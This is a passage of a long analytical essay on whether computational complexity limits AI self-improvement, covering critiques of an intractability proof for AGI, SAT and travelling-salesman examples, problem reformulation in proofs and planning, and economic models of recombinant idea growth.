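The flaw is in the definition of the data distribution, D. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the description of the problem uses D for the distribution of human behaviour, while the proof uses it for any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time.

Because of this difference, the argument fails at the step where the learning method receives samples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those samples have nothing to do with people, so a method that learns human behaviour well might fail on them completely, and then nobody could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The appendix avoids this by requiring the method to learn "regardless of the distribution". The proof then works, but it now concerns a machine that can learn any efficiently computable pattern, and researchers already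 knew that some such patterns are too hard to learn.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if sound, would also prove that tasks machines can learn are intractable. The mathematics stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for training and testing image recognition. Learning to classify ImageNet would then have to be intractable, but neural networks do it well. The same reasoning would apply to the trivial task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

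These tasks are feasible because they have structure. Natural images, for example, have regularities that convolutional neural networks learn easily because the networks' design suits them. This built-in preference for some patterns over others is called an inductive bias. Human behaviour is also highly structured. A record of human chess moves, for instance, has to reflect the rules of chess. To repair the theorem, someone would have to define the distribution of human behaviour precisely and show that no feasible inductive bias suits it.

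A defender could look for a part of human behaviour that a machine can't learn. For example, people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and a machine can't learn to predict the output if the key is secret. Guerzhoy replies that this is not an interesting failure. If the data include the intermediate steps or the program the person is following, the learning problem may become much easier. It is also hard to see why an AI would need to predict such output to do AI research.

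None of this proves that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. Evolution and upbringing did produce human-like behaviour, but this is weak evidence about how hard the search was, because of a selection effect that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raise and Chalmers discusses. Even if intelligence evolved on only a tiny fraction of planets, anyone able to ask how hard the search was would be living on one of them. Chalmers agrees with them that the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses is better evidence, because this selection effect doesn't account for it.

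Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without discussing Guerzhoy's objection, but they allow that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks". This is a large concession for self-improvement, because an AI that designs better AI doesn't have to act like a person in most situations. They would probably answer that reasoning and problem-solving are open-ended abilities, so the theorem applies to them. That answer has the same gap as the original proof, because it requires showing that the problems AI researchers actually face are as hard to learn as arbitrary ones.

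### The general argument

Most people who cite complexity theory against an intelligence explosion have something looser in mind than these proofs. Gwern reconstructs it in eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in difficult complexity classes.
2. An agent can solve such a task only when the problem is small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than others can.
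4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If this is true of each AI, it is true of all AIs together.
8. AI will therefore have only a small total effect in the long term.

Gwern accepts the form of the argument but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false. The seventh is just as doubtful, since many small effects can add up to a large one. Much of the disagreement is about the first two steps, which treat the hardest instances of a problem as typical.

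### Near-optimal answers and typical instances

Naam cited the travelling salesman problem as exponentially difficult. For 85,900 cities, the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. Even so, as Gwern notes, researchers have found an optimal tour of 85,900 cities. They proved it was optimal without examining the alternatives one by one.

Larger instances become manageable if a nearly optimal answer will do. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the optimum. On a 10,000-kilometre route, that is less than five kilometres. Researchers can establish this gap without knowing the best tour by calculating a lower bound on its length. Removing the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computing, and most users have no reason to do it.

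Approximation is not always this easy. If the distances between cities can be arbitrary numbers, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tour within any fixed factor of the optimum, unless P = NP. Cities on a map are easier because a direct trip is never longer than a detour. So Walsh was right that some problems are hard even to approximate, but here too the result depends on whether the instances have a structure that an algorithm can use.

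SAT is a more striking case. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, who translated planning problems into logical formulas and gave them to SAT solvers. One formula, from a benchmark about satellites, had 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses. The number of ways to set those variables has nearly six million digits. Rintanen's planner found a solution in 14.5 seconds, excluding translation time, without undoing a choice. He calls this an extreme case and says more typical SAT instances have fewer than two million variables.

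Solvers have since gone beyond routine planning. Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Marijn Heule as saying that SAT has solved several mathematical problems "for which there is no human proof". Companies and researchers also routinely use SAT solvers for computer security and checking programs.

The number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a formula is to solve. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the kind that protects internet traffic, can also be written as a SAT problem. The formula describes a circuit that multiplies two unknown numbers, and a straightforward version has several million variables. It is smaller than the satellite formula, but no SAT solver is known to be able to solve it. The planning problem has many constraints that quickly lead a solver to an answer. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut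 for factoring, which is why cryptographers rely on it.

*A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* makes the same distinction for proteins. Predicting how an arbitrary chain of amino acids folds may be intractable, but over billions of years evolution has kept sequences that fold reliably. The post calls these "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean". AlphaFold's success on natural proteins is therefore poor evidence that folding is easy in general. The post adds that an algorithm may be able to predict even how natural proteins fold only after vast amounts of earlier work to gather examples.

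This could mean either faster or slower AI self-improvement. The designs that matter might form a similar island, in which good designs resemble one another and a search can move between them. But AI researchers may also have made their progress so far because they started in an unusually easy region. We can't infer which is true from the worst-case hardness of the whole design space.

An algorithm can also be faster because it is less general. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs about 20 million comparisons in the worst case. If the items are whole numbers in a known range, a computer can sort them in a few passes without comparing them, so the lower bound for comparison sorting does not apply. Switching to a different problem that serves the same purpose can save far more, but finding a suitable one takes some insight.

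### Larger problems and small advantages

The third step in the reconstruction assumes that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems. Gwern replies that complexity theory leaves out constant factors by design, such as hardware speed and code quality. These can differ by several orders of magnitude, which he thinks is enough to make the largest solvable problem two or ten times larger.

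This is true for problems that can be solved in polynomial time. But if a problem takes 2^n steps, a thousandfold speed-up adds only ten to the largest solvable n. To make much progress on an exponential problem, an agent has to reduce the base of the exponential. With 2^50 steps available, an algorithm that takes 2^n steps can handle n = 50, while one that takes 1.1^n steps can handle n = 363. The second algorithm is still exponential, so it is consistent with a theorem that rules out polynomial algorithms. A better heuristic can therefore help far more than faster hardware.

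The fourth and fifth steps concern how much a small advantage matters. In the earlier example of the chess program Komodo, a moderate advantage in each game became near-certain victory over a match. A small advantage on each move also adds up over a single game. A player who makes a serious mistake on 2% of moves has a 45% chance of getting through 40 moves without one. Halving the error rate raises that chance to 67%.

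In another of Gwern's examples, a shipping company that removed the last 1% or 2% of inefficiency from its planning would have a major advantage, because its profits are only a few percent of revenue. If profit is 4% of revenue, cutting total costs by 1.5% raises profit by more than a third.

Gwern also suggests that success in research may be the product of several factors, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. Improving each of ten such factors by 10% would multiply output by 2.6. But advantages don't always compound. If a project takes one month of thinking and two months of waiting for an experiment, an AI that thinks instantly would finish it only 1.5 times as fast.

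Animal brains are good evidence that diminishing returns can still have large consequences. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern doubts that intelligence rises in proportion, so each added neuron has probably contributed less than the one before. Humans still went to the moon and drove many other species to extinction. Neuron counts are a crude measure, partly because larger bodies need more neurons, so the comparison can't show how much an AI would gain from more computing.

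### Problems that stay hard

A complexity theorist can grant all this and still argue that some important problems are hard in practice as well as in the worst case. One is breaking encryption. Another is predicting chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially.

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches a fixed size. Starting with measurements a thousand times as precise allows ten more doublings, which extends the forecast by 20 days. Measurements a million times as precise extend it by 40 days. The gain is logarithmic, as it was for the chess machine that searched 3.9 extra plies with a millionfold increase in computing, but here faster computers alone don't help, because even a perfect simulation goes wrong if it starts from imperfect measurements.

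If economies and political conflicts behave similarly, a superintelligent planner would have less of an advantage over people in long-range forecasting than its other abilities suggest. It could respond by controlling events instead of predicting them. Gwern quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a prediction by John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A cyclist, for example, keeps an unstable machine upright with small corrections, without predicting its exact path. But control requires continual feedback and the power to intervene, which are not available to someone who can only forecast a distant event.

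AI research depends only partly on this kind of forecasting. A researcher who can test a change in a small model and see the result within hours doesn't have to predict much. The difficulty returns when a change shows its value only in a very large model, because each test is then slow and expensive.

### What the theorems limit

If the standard conjectures are true, no AI will have an efficient algorithm that solves every instance of SAT exactly, or one that learns every efficiently computable pattern from examples. Whether or not those conjectures hold, no AI can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property. So a self-improving AI can't rely on one efficient method that works on everything, and it can't demand infallible proof of general intelligence from every candidate successor.

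In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson writes that P ≠ NP would restrict all classical digital computation and might plausibly apply to human brains too. P ≠ NP therefore can't explain why machines would stop at roughly the human level. Aaronson adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one, since a polynomial algorithm might still be too slow to use. A fast algorithm could quickly find the shortest program that fits a given set of examples, and the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues would then rest on a false assumption.

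Between these extremes, the theorems place no useful bound on the speed of self-improvement. Gwern argues that deriving such a bound from computing resources would require a far more detailed analysis, connecting the performance of algorithms to AI capabilities, those capabilities to success on a range of tasks, and that success to the additional resources it brings.

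## How reformulating a problem can remove the explosion

The sceptics calculate how far extra computing will take a fixed method of solution. The main reply is that an intelligent system can change the method. In particular, it can reformulate the problem, restating it in a different representation so that far fewer candidates need examining. Some changes of method only cut the work by a fixed factor, while others remove the exponential growth altogether.

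### A lock that clicks

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 100^10 = 10^20 combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly needs about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 trials each, and open the safe after about 500.

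An eleventh dial would multiply the number of trials by 100 on the silent lock, but add only 50 on the clicking one. The increase is that small only if each dial clicks independently of the others. If the dials clicked only in pairs, when both settings were right, the burglar would need about 25,000 trials. If they clicked only in two groups of five, the burglar would need about 10^10. The number of trials grows exponentially with the size of the groups that have to be right together, but only linearly with the number of groups. Bremermann's two genes were such a group, because they raised fitness only if both changed.

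The click came from a defect in the safe, though, and no amount of intelligence would help a burglar open a safe that didn't click. A reasoner can only use partial feedback that already exists, or look for a description of the problem that provides some.

Simon also told a parable about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, so whenever the telephone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls apart and he starts again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. Simon estimated that with a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. The true ratio is about 2,000, because Simon assumed that Hora adds an average of five parts per attempt, when nine in ten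 attempts succeed and use all ten. The growth rate matters more than the ratio, because doubling the number of parts would roughly double Hora's work but multiply Tempus's by more than 20,000.

Simon called the underlying property near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups, with strong interactions within each group and weak ones between groups. His example was a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperature differences even out within each room in hours but take several days to even out across the building. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe temperatures throughout the building.

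Nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems. Simon argued that they are still common in nature because things made of stable sub-units are the ones that have had time to evolve. He also allowed for another explanation, that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our observation and understanding.

Tests on small models give AI researchers feedback somewhat like the clicks in Simon's safe example. How much these tests help depends on whether improvements work independently or only in combination, and we can't determine that from Simon's argument.

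### Dominoes on a chessboard

Simon wrote that how complex a structure is depends critically on how we describe it. An example is the mutilated chessboard, a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two adjacent squares. A program that tries one placement after another must search a great many arrangements. For scale, the intact board has 12,988,816 complete coverings and many more partial ones.

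If the squares are coloured as on a chessboard, every domino covers one black square and one white one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, no covering exists. Counting the colours makes the search unnecessary, and the same argument works for a board of any even size.

McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, conjectured that this problem would be very difficult for theorem-proving programs. The problem is easy to state in formal logic, but the formal statement doesn't mention colours. McCarthy couldn't see how to use the counting argument to guide the proof methods of the time, so he offered the puzzle as a challenge to people who were optimistic about those methods.

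The mutilated chessboard problem was still difficult for SAT solvers half a century later. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, by Heule, Kiesl and Biere, describes a version with one true-or-false variable for each possible position of a domino. A 20 × 20 board needs only 760 variables, compared with 19.89 million in Rintanen's satellite formula. Yet at the 2018 SAT Competition, no solver could handle the two largest boards, 19 × 19 and 20 × 20, within 5,000 seconds. A person can see at once that dominoes won't cover the 19 × 19 board, because removing two corners leaves an odd number of squares.

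Adding the colours to the formula isn't enough, because the solver also needs a way of reasoning that can use them. The formula could require at least one domino on each of the 32 white squares and allow at most one on each of the 30 black ones. Heule and colleagues note that this kind of formula is still hard for resolution, the type of reasoning that most SAT solvers use, but easy for a method that can add up inequalities. Adding them up shows that there must be at least 32 dominoes and at most 30.

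They also found a completely different short argument. Two horizontal dominoes, one above the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. Any covering that uses the horizontal pair can be changed into one that uses the vertical pair, so a solver can rule out the horizontal pair everywhere. Ruling out this pattern and one other takes a number of clauses proportional to n³ for an n × n board. An ordinary SAT solver can then finish easily. Heule and colleagues produced a proof for a 50 × 50 board in about a second.

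The researchers noticed the argument while studying proofs that a modified solver had generated automatically. The solver wasn't particularly good at the puzzle, and the researchers themselves picked out the pattern and wrote a tool to apply it.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Chess programs can also skip most of a search without changing the result, but they save much less. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Suppose the program has found that White's first move guarantees a score of 5, and the first reply it checks to the second move leaves White with 3. Black can choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most 3 and the program can ignore the other two replies. If the same happens with the third move, the program examines five positions instead of nine and still finds the best move.

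This technique is alpha-beta pruning. At best, it lets a program consider all the options at only half the levels of the search. To show that White can get at least a certain score, the program has to examine one White move at each turn, but every Black reply. To show that White can't get more, it has to examine every White move, but only one reply to each. Each of these tasks takes b^(d/2) positions if the depth d is even, and they have one position in common. The total is

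2b^(d/2) − 1 instead of b^d.

The effective branching factor falls from b to √b, or, for chess, from 35 to about 5.9. The chess machine from the earlier example, with time for 180 million positions per move, could complete five plies by exhaustive search. With perfect pruning it could complete ten, which takes about 105 million positions. A millionfold increase in computing would then add 7.8 plies instead of 3.9. This is a large practical gain, but the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth.

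Perfect pruning also requires the program to try the best move first in every position, and a program that could always do that would hardly need to search. If it tries the moves in the worst order, pruning saves no work. Chess programs therefore use heuristics, some of them learned, to guess which moves to try first.

### Pigeons and holes

Theorists have proved that the chessboard puzzle requires exponentially long proofs in resolution, so even a better solver would take exponential time if it relied on resolution. The first results of this kind concerned an even simpler fact, the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes if each needs its own.

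To write this as a formula, we use one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Some clauses require every pigeon to be in a hole, and the rest forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. With eleven pigeons and ten holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses. The task is to prove that no setting of the variables satisfies all the clauses.

Resolution has a single rule, which infers "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A proof applies this rule repeatedly until it reaches a contradiction. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle must be exponentially long. Nordström and de Rezende (2023) write in *Lecture 20* that resolution "has no clue how to count". Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, describe Haken's bound only as superpolynomial and credit the exponential bounds to later authors.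 The descriptions probably differ because they measure the bound differently. Haken's bound is exponential in the number of holes, n, but the formula grows as n³, so the bound is weaker as a function of the formula's length.

Stephen Cook had published a way around this nine years earlier, in *A short proof of the pigeon hole principle using extended resolution*. Extended resolution is resolution that can also define new variables as abbreviations for combinations of old ones. Cook's definitions describe the same problem with the last pigeon and the last hole removed. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the removed pigeon's hole. So if n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing, then n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes the same way. After enough repetitions, two pigeons would have to fit into one hole without sharing, which is a contradiction.

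Each repetition takes at most on the order of n³ steps, and there are about n repetitions, so the whole proof grows as n⁴. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) has since reduced this to n³ in the standard proof format for SAT solvers, again by breaking the problem into smaller versions of itself.

Proofs can also be shortened without new definitions. Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, found polynomial-size proofs in Frege systems, which resemble textbook logic and allow more complicated statements at each step. Heule, Kiesl and Biere (2019), in *Strong Extension-Free Proof Systems*, obtained short proofs of hard formulas without new variables. They let a solver add statements that don't follow from the formula but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, which is the reasoning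 behind the swapped dominoes.

The limits of resolution apply to software that people use. According to *Lower bounds for set-blocked clauses proofs* (2024), modern SAT solvers essentially search for resolution proofs, so they can't finish faster than the shortest such proof allows. This holds for any hardware and any rule for choosing what to try next.

The difficulty also arises outside puzzles. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) gives a lower bound on the length of resolution proofs that (a × b) × c equals a × (b × c), written out for the circuits that multiply n-bit numbers. The length is at least roughly 2 to the power (n/log n)^(1/4), which grows more slowly than 2^n but faster than any polynomial. This helps explain why SAT solvers are so bad at reasoning about multiplication.

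Repetition can also make proofs long. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, report that SAT solvers' proofs often contain hundreds of millions of steps, with the same pattern repeated for different variables. In their format, a proof can establish a general lemma once, then apply it in many places and use it inside other lemmas, much like Hora's sub-assemblies.

### Three effects of a better method

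A better method can reduce the constant factor, reduce the exponent or replace exponential growth with polynomial growth. The table compares these effects for a problem that originally takes 2^n steps.

| Method | Steps needed | Largest n with 10^12 steps | Largest n with 10^18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2^n | 39 | 59 |
| Smaller constant | 2^n / 1,000 | 49 | 69 |
| Smaller exponent | 2^(n/2) | 79 | 119 |
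| Polynomial | n⁴ | 1,000 | 31,622 |

With a smaller constant, a millionfold increase in computing still adds only 20 to the largest solvable n. Halving the exponent, as perfect alpha-beta pruning does, doubles both the largest solvable n and the amount that the extra computing adds to it. With the polynomial method, the same increase in computing multiplies the largest solvable n by about 32, although the method is slower for problems smaller than n = 16.

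With a smaller constant or a single halving of the exponent, a self-improving AI would therefore still make only the linear progress that sceptics expect from exponentially growing computing power. Halving the exponent at regular intervals would make n grow exponentially, but alpha-beta pruning halves it only once, and each further halving would need a new idea.

### Subgoals and abstraction

A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. If the plan takes 20 steps and each step has ten options, there are 10^20 possible sequences. Suppose the program knows three evenly spaced intermediate states that the plan can pass through. It can then run four searches of five steps each, with 400,000 sequences in total. Like the clicks of the lock, these subgoals let the program solve the problem one part at a time. If longer plans have more subgoals at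 the same spacing, the work grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. Richard Korf analysed such savings quantitatively in 1987.

The program still has to find the subgoals, and one way is abstraction. It first ignores some details and solves the simplified problem, much as a driver chooses the motorways before thinking about side streets. Each step of the simplified plan then becomes a subgoal for a more detailed plan. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows that, under a stated set of assumptions, this reduces the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

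*A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* says that such assumptions would be difficult to guarantee in general, and presents an algorithm that looks for promising abstractions. The algorithm automatically reformulates the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. A good abstraction can eliminate the search for the right moves, but the program still has to write them all down, and the shortest solution for n discs has 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a million for 20 discs.

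Decomposition fails when the parts interact too strongly. Korf (1985) discusses the 2 × 2 × 2 version of Rubik's Cube, where the natural subgoals are to put the pieces in place one after another. Every known method has to disturb pieces that are already in place. Korf's solution was to search for macro-operators, fixed sequences of moves that the solver treats as single moves. A sequence may disturb earlier pieces as long as it restores them by the end, so the solver can reach the subgoals one at a time.

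A bad abstraction can even create an explosion. Backstrom and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, construct a problem that amounts to a stack of paired switches, all initially off. The goal is to turn on both switches in the top pair. In every pair except the bottom one, switch A moves only when both switches in the pair below are off, and switch B moves only when both are on.

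A planner that deals with A first can turn it on immediately, then turn on the pair below, then turn on B. If it deals with B first, it has to turn on the pair below, turn on B, turn the pair below off again, and then turn on A. Each additional pair adds two moves to the first plan and more than doubles the length of the second. With 20 pairs, the first plan has 40 moves and the second has 2,097,150.

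Both plans come from abstractions that guarantee the planner never has to backtrack between levels, and a standard program for generating abstractions chooses between them arbitrarily. Without abstraction, an ordinary planner with a common heuristic solves the problem in polynomial time. Backstrom and Jonsson also consider the conditions for reducing search from exponential to linear time very strong and unlikely to hold in many real applications.

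### How far the examples generalise

The chessboard and the pigeonhole formulas show that an explosion can come from how we represent a problem or reason about it, rather than from the problem itself. This is a serious objection to any argument that infers how hard it is to find a better AI design directly from the size of the design space.

But some hard problems may have no convenient restatement. These examples are famous because someone found a short argument, so they leave out the problems for which nobody has found one. There are also theoretical reasons to expect some explosions to remain. A proof system with short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula can exist only if NP equals co-NP, the class of problems for which an algorithm can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. Most theorists expect that NP and co-NP differ.

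*Time and Space Bounds for Planning* gives similar results for planning. Under assumptions such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, many classes of planning problems either have a polynomial algorithm or take at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive c. In many cases the bounds rule out even a slightly smaller exponent, so no method could halve it, as alpha-beta pruning does in chess. These results apply to the hardest instances. The reported algorithm for 3-SAT would overturn the Exponential Time Hypothesis if it holds up under review.

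A short solution may also exist without being easy to find. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) describes a solver that can introduce new variables as Cook did. On the mutilated chessboard problem, straightforward versions of the solver still scaled exponentially, but performance improved greatly when the solver worked through the board column by column.

Machines have recently become much better at finding restatements. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, asked a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol to write specialised SAT solvers for 189 families of formulas. Many of these solvers recover structure that was lost when the original problem was turned into a formula. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting, since there are more rooks than the rows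 can hold. McCarthy had thought this kind of step would be very difficult for a program.

In 64% of cases, the specialised solvers beat whichever of four competition-winning solvers was best for the family. On a score that combines running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas, they were 12 times better on average, or five times better when the time to check their answers is included. In 32 families they were more than a thousand times better, excluding checking time. The formulas were of limited size, so these results don't show how often an agent turned exponential growth into polynomial growth.

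In the worst case, a specialised solver scored 10,000 times worse than the ordinary one. The test set for that family contained a formula with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered, and the agent had never seen one like it. Green and colleagues also found that the agents succeeded by selecting techniques from the existing literature, not by developing new algorithms. About four in five of the agents' solvers combined more than one technique.

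## The case that combinatorial growth supplies new ideas

The agents that wrote specialised SAT solvers mostly combined techniques from the existing literature. Some economists think innovation in general works this way. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. If new ideas are combinations of old ones, a combinatorial explosion also increases the number of possible discoveries, and each discovery becomes an ingredient for others. The economist Paul Romer observed in 1993 that a children's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe.

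Most of those combinations are useless. According to a story that Jones repeats, the economist George Akerlof responded to Romer's calculations by asking whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. How much a growing supply of combinations helps depends on how hard it is to tell the good ones from the useless ones, and the economists who model this make very different assumptions about that difficulty.

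### Weitzman's recombinant growth

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared innovation to the way an agricultural research station develops better plants by cross-pollinating existing varieties. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, set out his model in formulas. If ideas combine in pairs, A ideas form A(A − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas form 4,950.

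If one new pair of ideas in a hundred always produces a useful idea, each new idea leads to about A/100 more, where A is the number of existing ideas it can pair with. That ratio is like the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's uranium pile, except that it rises as ideas accumulate, so knowledge would grow faster than any exponential. With 200 ideas, each batch of discoveries would be about twice as large as the last, and with 1,000 it would be about ten times as large.

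Weitzman avoids this result by making success depend on spending. If researchers divide a budget B equally among H new pairs, the number of useful ideas they get is

H × π(B/H),

where π is the probability that a pair succeeds, given the amount spent on it. This probability is zero without spending, and it rises with diminishing returns. For illustration, let π(x) = x/(1 + x) and let the budget be 1,000. Then 100 pairs produce 91 useful ideas, 1,000 pairs produce 500, 10,000 produce 909 and a million produce 999. More pairs help at first, but no number of them can produce more than 1,000 ideas, because each pair gets less money. Once pairs are plentiful, only a bigger budget makes much difference.

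Weitzman assumed that the economy spends a constant share of its output on research. New ideas raise output, which raises the research budget, and the economy settles into steady exponential growth. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited by how many potential ideas people can turn into something usable, not by how many they can come up with.

Having many possible combinations doesn't guarantee even steady growth. Tsur and Zemel modeled an economy in which research spending is a choice, and found that if the economy starts with too little capital, research may never be worthwhile. The economy then stagnates with most of its possible combinations untried.

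If processing is the limit, AI systems that do research could raise it. But the steady growth in Weitzman's model also depends on the cost of a useful idea falling towards a constant as pairs become abundant. The sceptics' central claim is that this cost rises, as it did in Naam's example of drug development, where each new drug costs more than the last. The model isn't evidence against that claim, because the falling cost is one of its assumptions.

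### The best of 2^N recipes

In Weitzman's model, the number of combinations has almost no effect on the long-run growth rate. Jones found this disappointing and built a model in which the number of combinations matters. He imagines a cookbook containing every possible recipe from N ingredients. Each recipe either includes an ingredient or leaves it out, so there are 2^N recipes. Each recipe's productivity is a random draw from the same distribution, and the economy uses only the best recipe.

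Let K be the number of recipes and let F̄(x) be the probability that a single recipe has a productivity above x. The probability that none of them does is

(1 − F̄(x))^K.

This is close to 1 when F̄(x) is far below 1/K, and close to 0 when F̄(x) is far above 1/K. The productivity of the best recipe, Z, will therefore usually be near the level at which

K × F̄(Z) = 1,

which means that we expect one recipe in K to be that good. For an exponential distribution with F̄(x) = e^(−x), this gives

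Z = ln K.

Doubling the number of recipes adds only ln 2, or about 0.69, to the productivity of the best one. This is the same logarithm that limits the chess machine. But every new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. Substituting K = 2^N gives

Z = N ln 2 ≈ 0.69N.

Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and the best has a productivity of about 6.9. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and the best has a productivity of about 13.9. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the productivity of the best recipe. This happens because the number of recipes grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, while the productivity of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number tested.

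N grows as researchers work through new ingredients. In the simplest version of Jones's model, each researcher works through a fixed number of new ingredients per year. A constant number of researchers would then improve the best recipe by a constant amount each year, so the percentage improvement would shrink. Exponential growth continues only if the number of researchers grows exponentially. Human populations may not grow that way for long, but the number of AI systems might, since their owners can run more copies as computing gets cheaper.

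### How the tail of the distribution changes the result

The exponential distribution is only one possibility. The outcome depends on how quickly very good recipes become rare, or how thick the distribution's upper tail is. The table applies the condition K × F̄(Z) = 1 to six distributions. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model life expectancy, has an extremely thin tail. In the power law, the probability of exceeding x is 1/x².

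| Distribution of productivity | Best recipe, N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 40 | Result if N grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | almost 1 | never exceeds 1 |
| Gompertz | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 | linear growth |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 | exponential, at half the growth rate of N |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.9 | 27.7 | exponential, at the growth rate of N |
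| Lognormal | 22 | 117 | 1,150 | faster than exponential |
| Power law | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | faster still |

The same combinatorial explosion can therefore lead to a ceiling, steady growth or an explosion in productivity. Jones argues for the middle rows on the grounds that many standard distributions have tails of this kind. That is a reason to take steady growth seriously, but it doesn't establish which row describes designs for AI systems.

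Applying this model to AI is also difficult because intelligence has no agreed unit, whereas economists can measure productivity in output per worker. A search that gives steady growth on one scale can give accelerating growth on another. For example, the normal and lognormal rows can describe the same recipes, with each lognormal value equal to e raised to the power of the normal one. Anyone who uses this model to predict an intelligence explosion therefore has to say what they are measuring and why that scale matters.

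### The cost of testing every recipe

The derivation assumes that researchers find the best of all 2^N recipes in a cookbook with N ingredients. Bremermann's problems with N yes-or-no variables have the same number of candidate solutions, and he considered a problem with 300 variables beyond any computer.

Weitzman and Jones make nearly opposite assumptions about this cost. Weitzman's researchers have to spend money on each combination, so a fixed budget buys a limited number of successes. Jones's researchers evaluate every recipe that a new ingredient makes possible, and the number of recipes doesn't affect how many ingredients they can handle. In the simplest version of the model, each new ingredient takes the same amount of work, even though the 41st adds about 1.1 trillion recipes and the 42nd adds 2.2 trillion. The work per recipe therefore effectively halves with each new ingredient.

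Suppose instead that each evaluation takes a fixed amount of computing, and that computing power doubles every year. The number of recipes researchers can evaluate then doubles every year too. With an exponential distribution, the best recipe improves by 0.69 a year, the linear progress that sceptics predict. Jones himself points out that the percentage growth rate would fall towards zero, a result he credits to the economist Samuel Kortum.

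With a power-law tail, growth would be exponential even if each evaluation always took the same resources. Under the power law in the table, doubling the number of recipes multiplies the productivity of the best one by √2, so doubling the number every year would improve the best one by 41% a year. Kortum showed in 1997 that an exponentially growing number of draws produces exponential growth if the distribution has such a tail. For the thinner tails that Jones prefers, growth depends on a way to evaluate recipes without testing each one.

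Jones gives several replies to the objection that researchers could not evaluate so many recipes. One is that only the good ideas take time to evaluate, since people can reject chicken ice cream at once. He compares this to chess grandmasters, who often find the best move without examining billions of positions. He also calculates that the number of recipes good enough to beat the previous best stays constant per researcher. The chance that the Kth recipe is the best so far is 1/K. Each new ingredient doubles the size of the cookbook, so it adds, on average, only about 0.69 new records that need a researcher's full attention.

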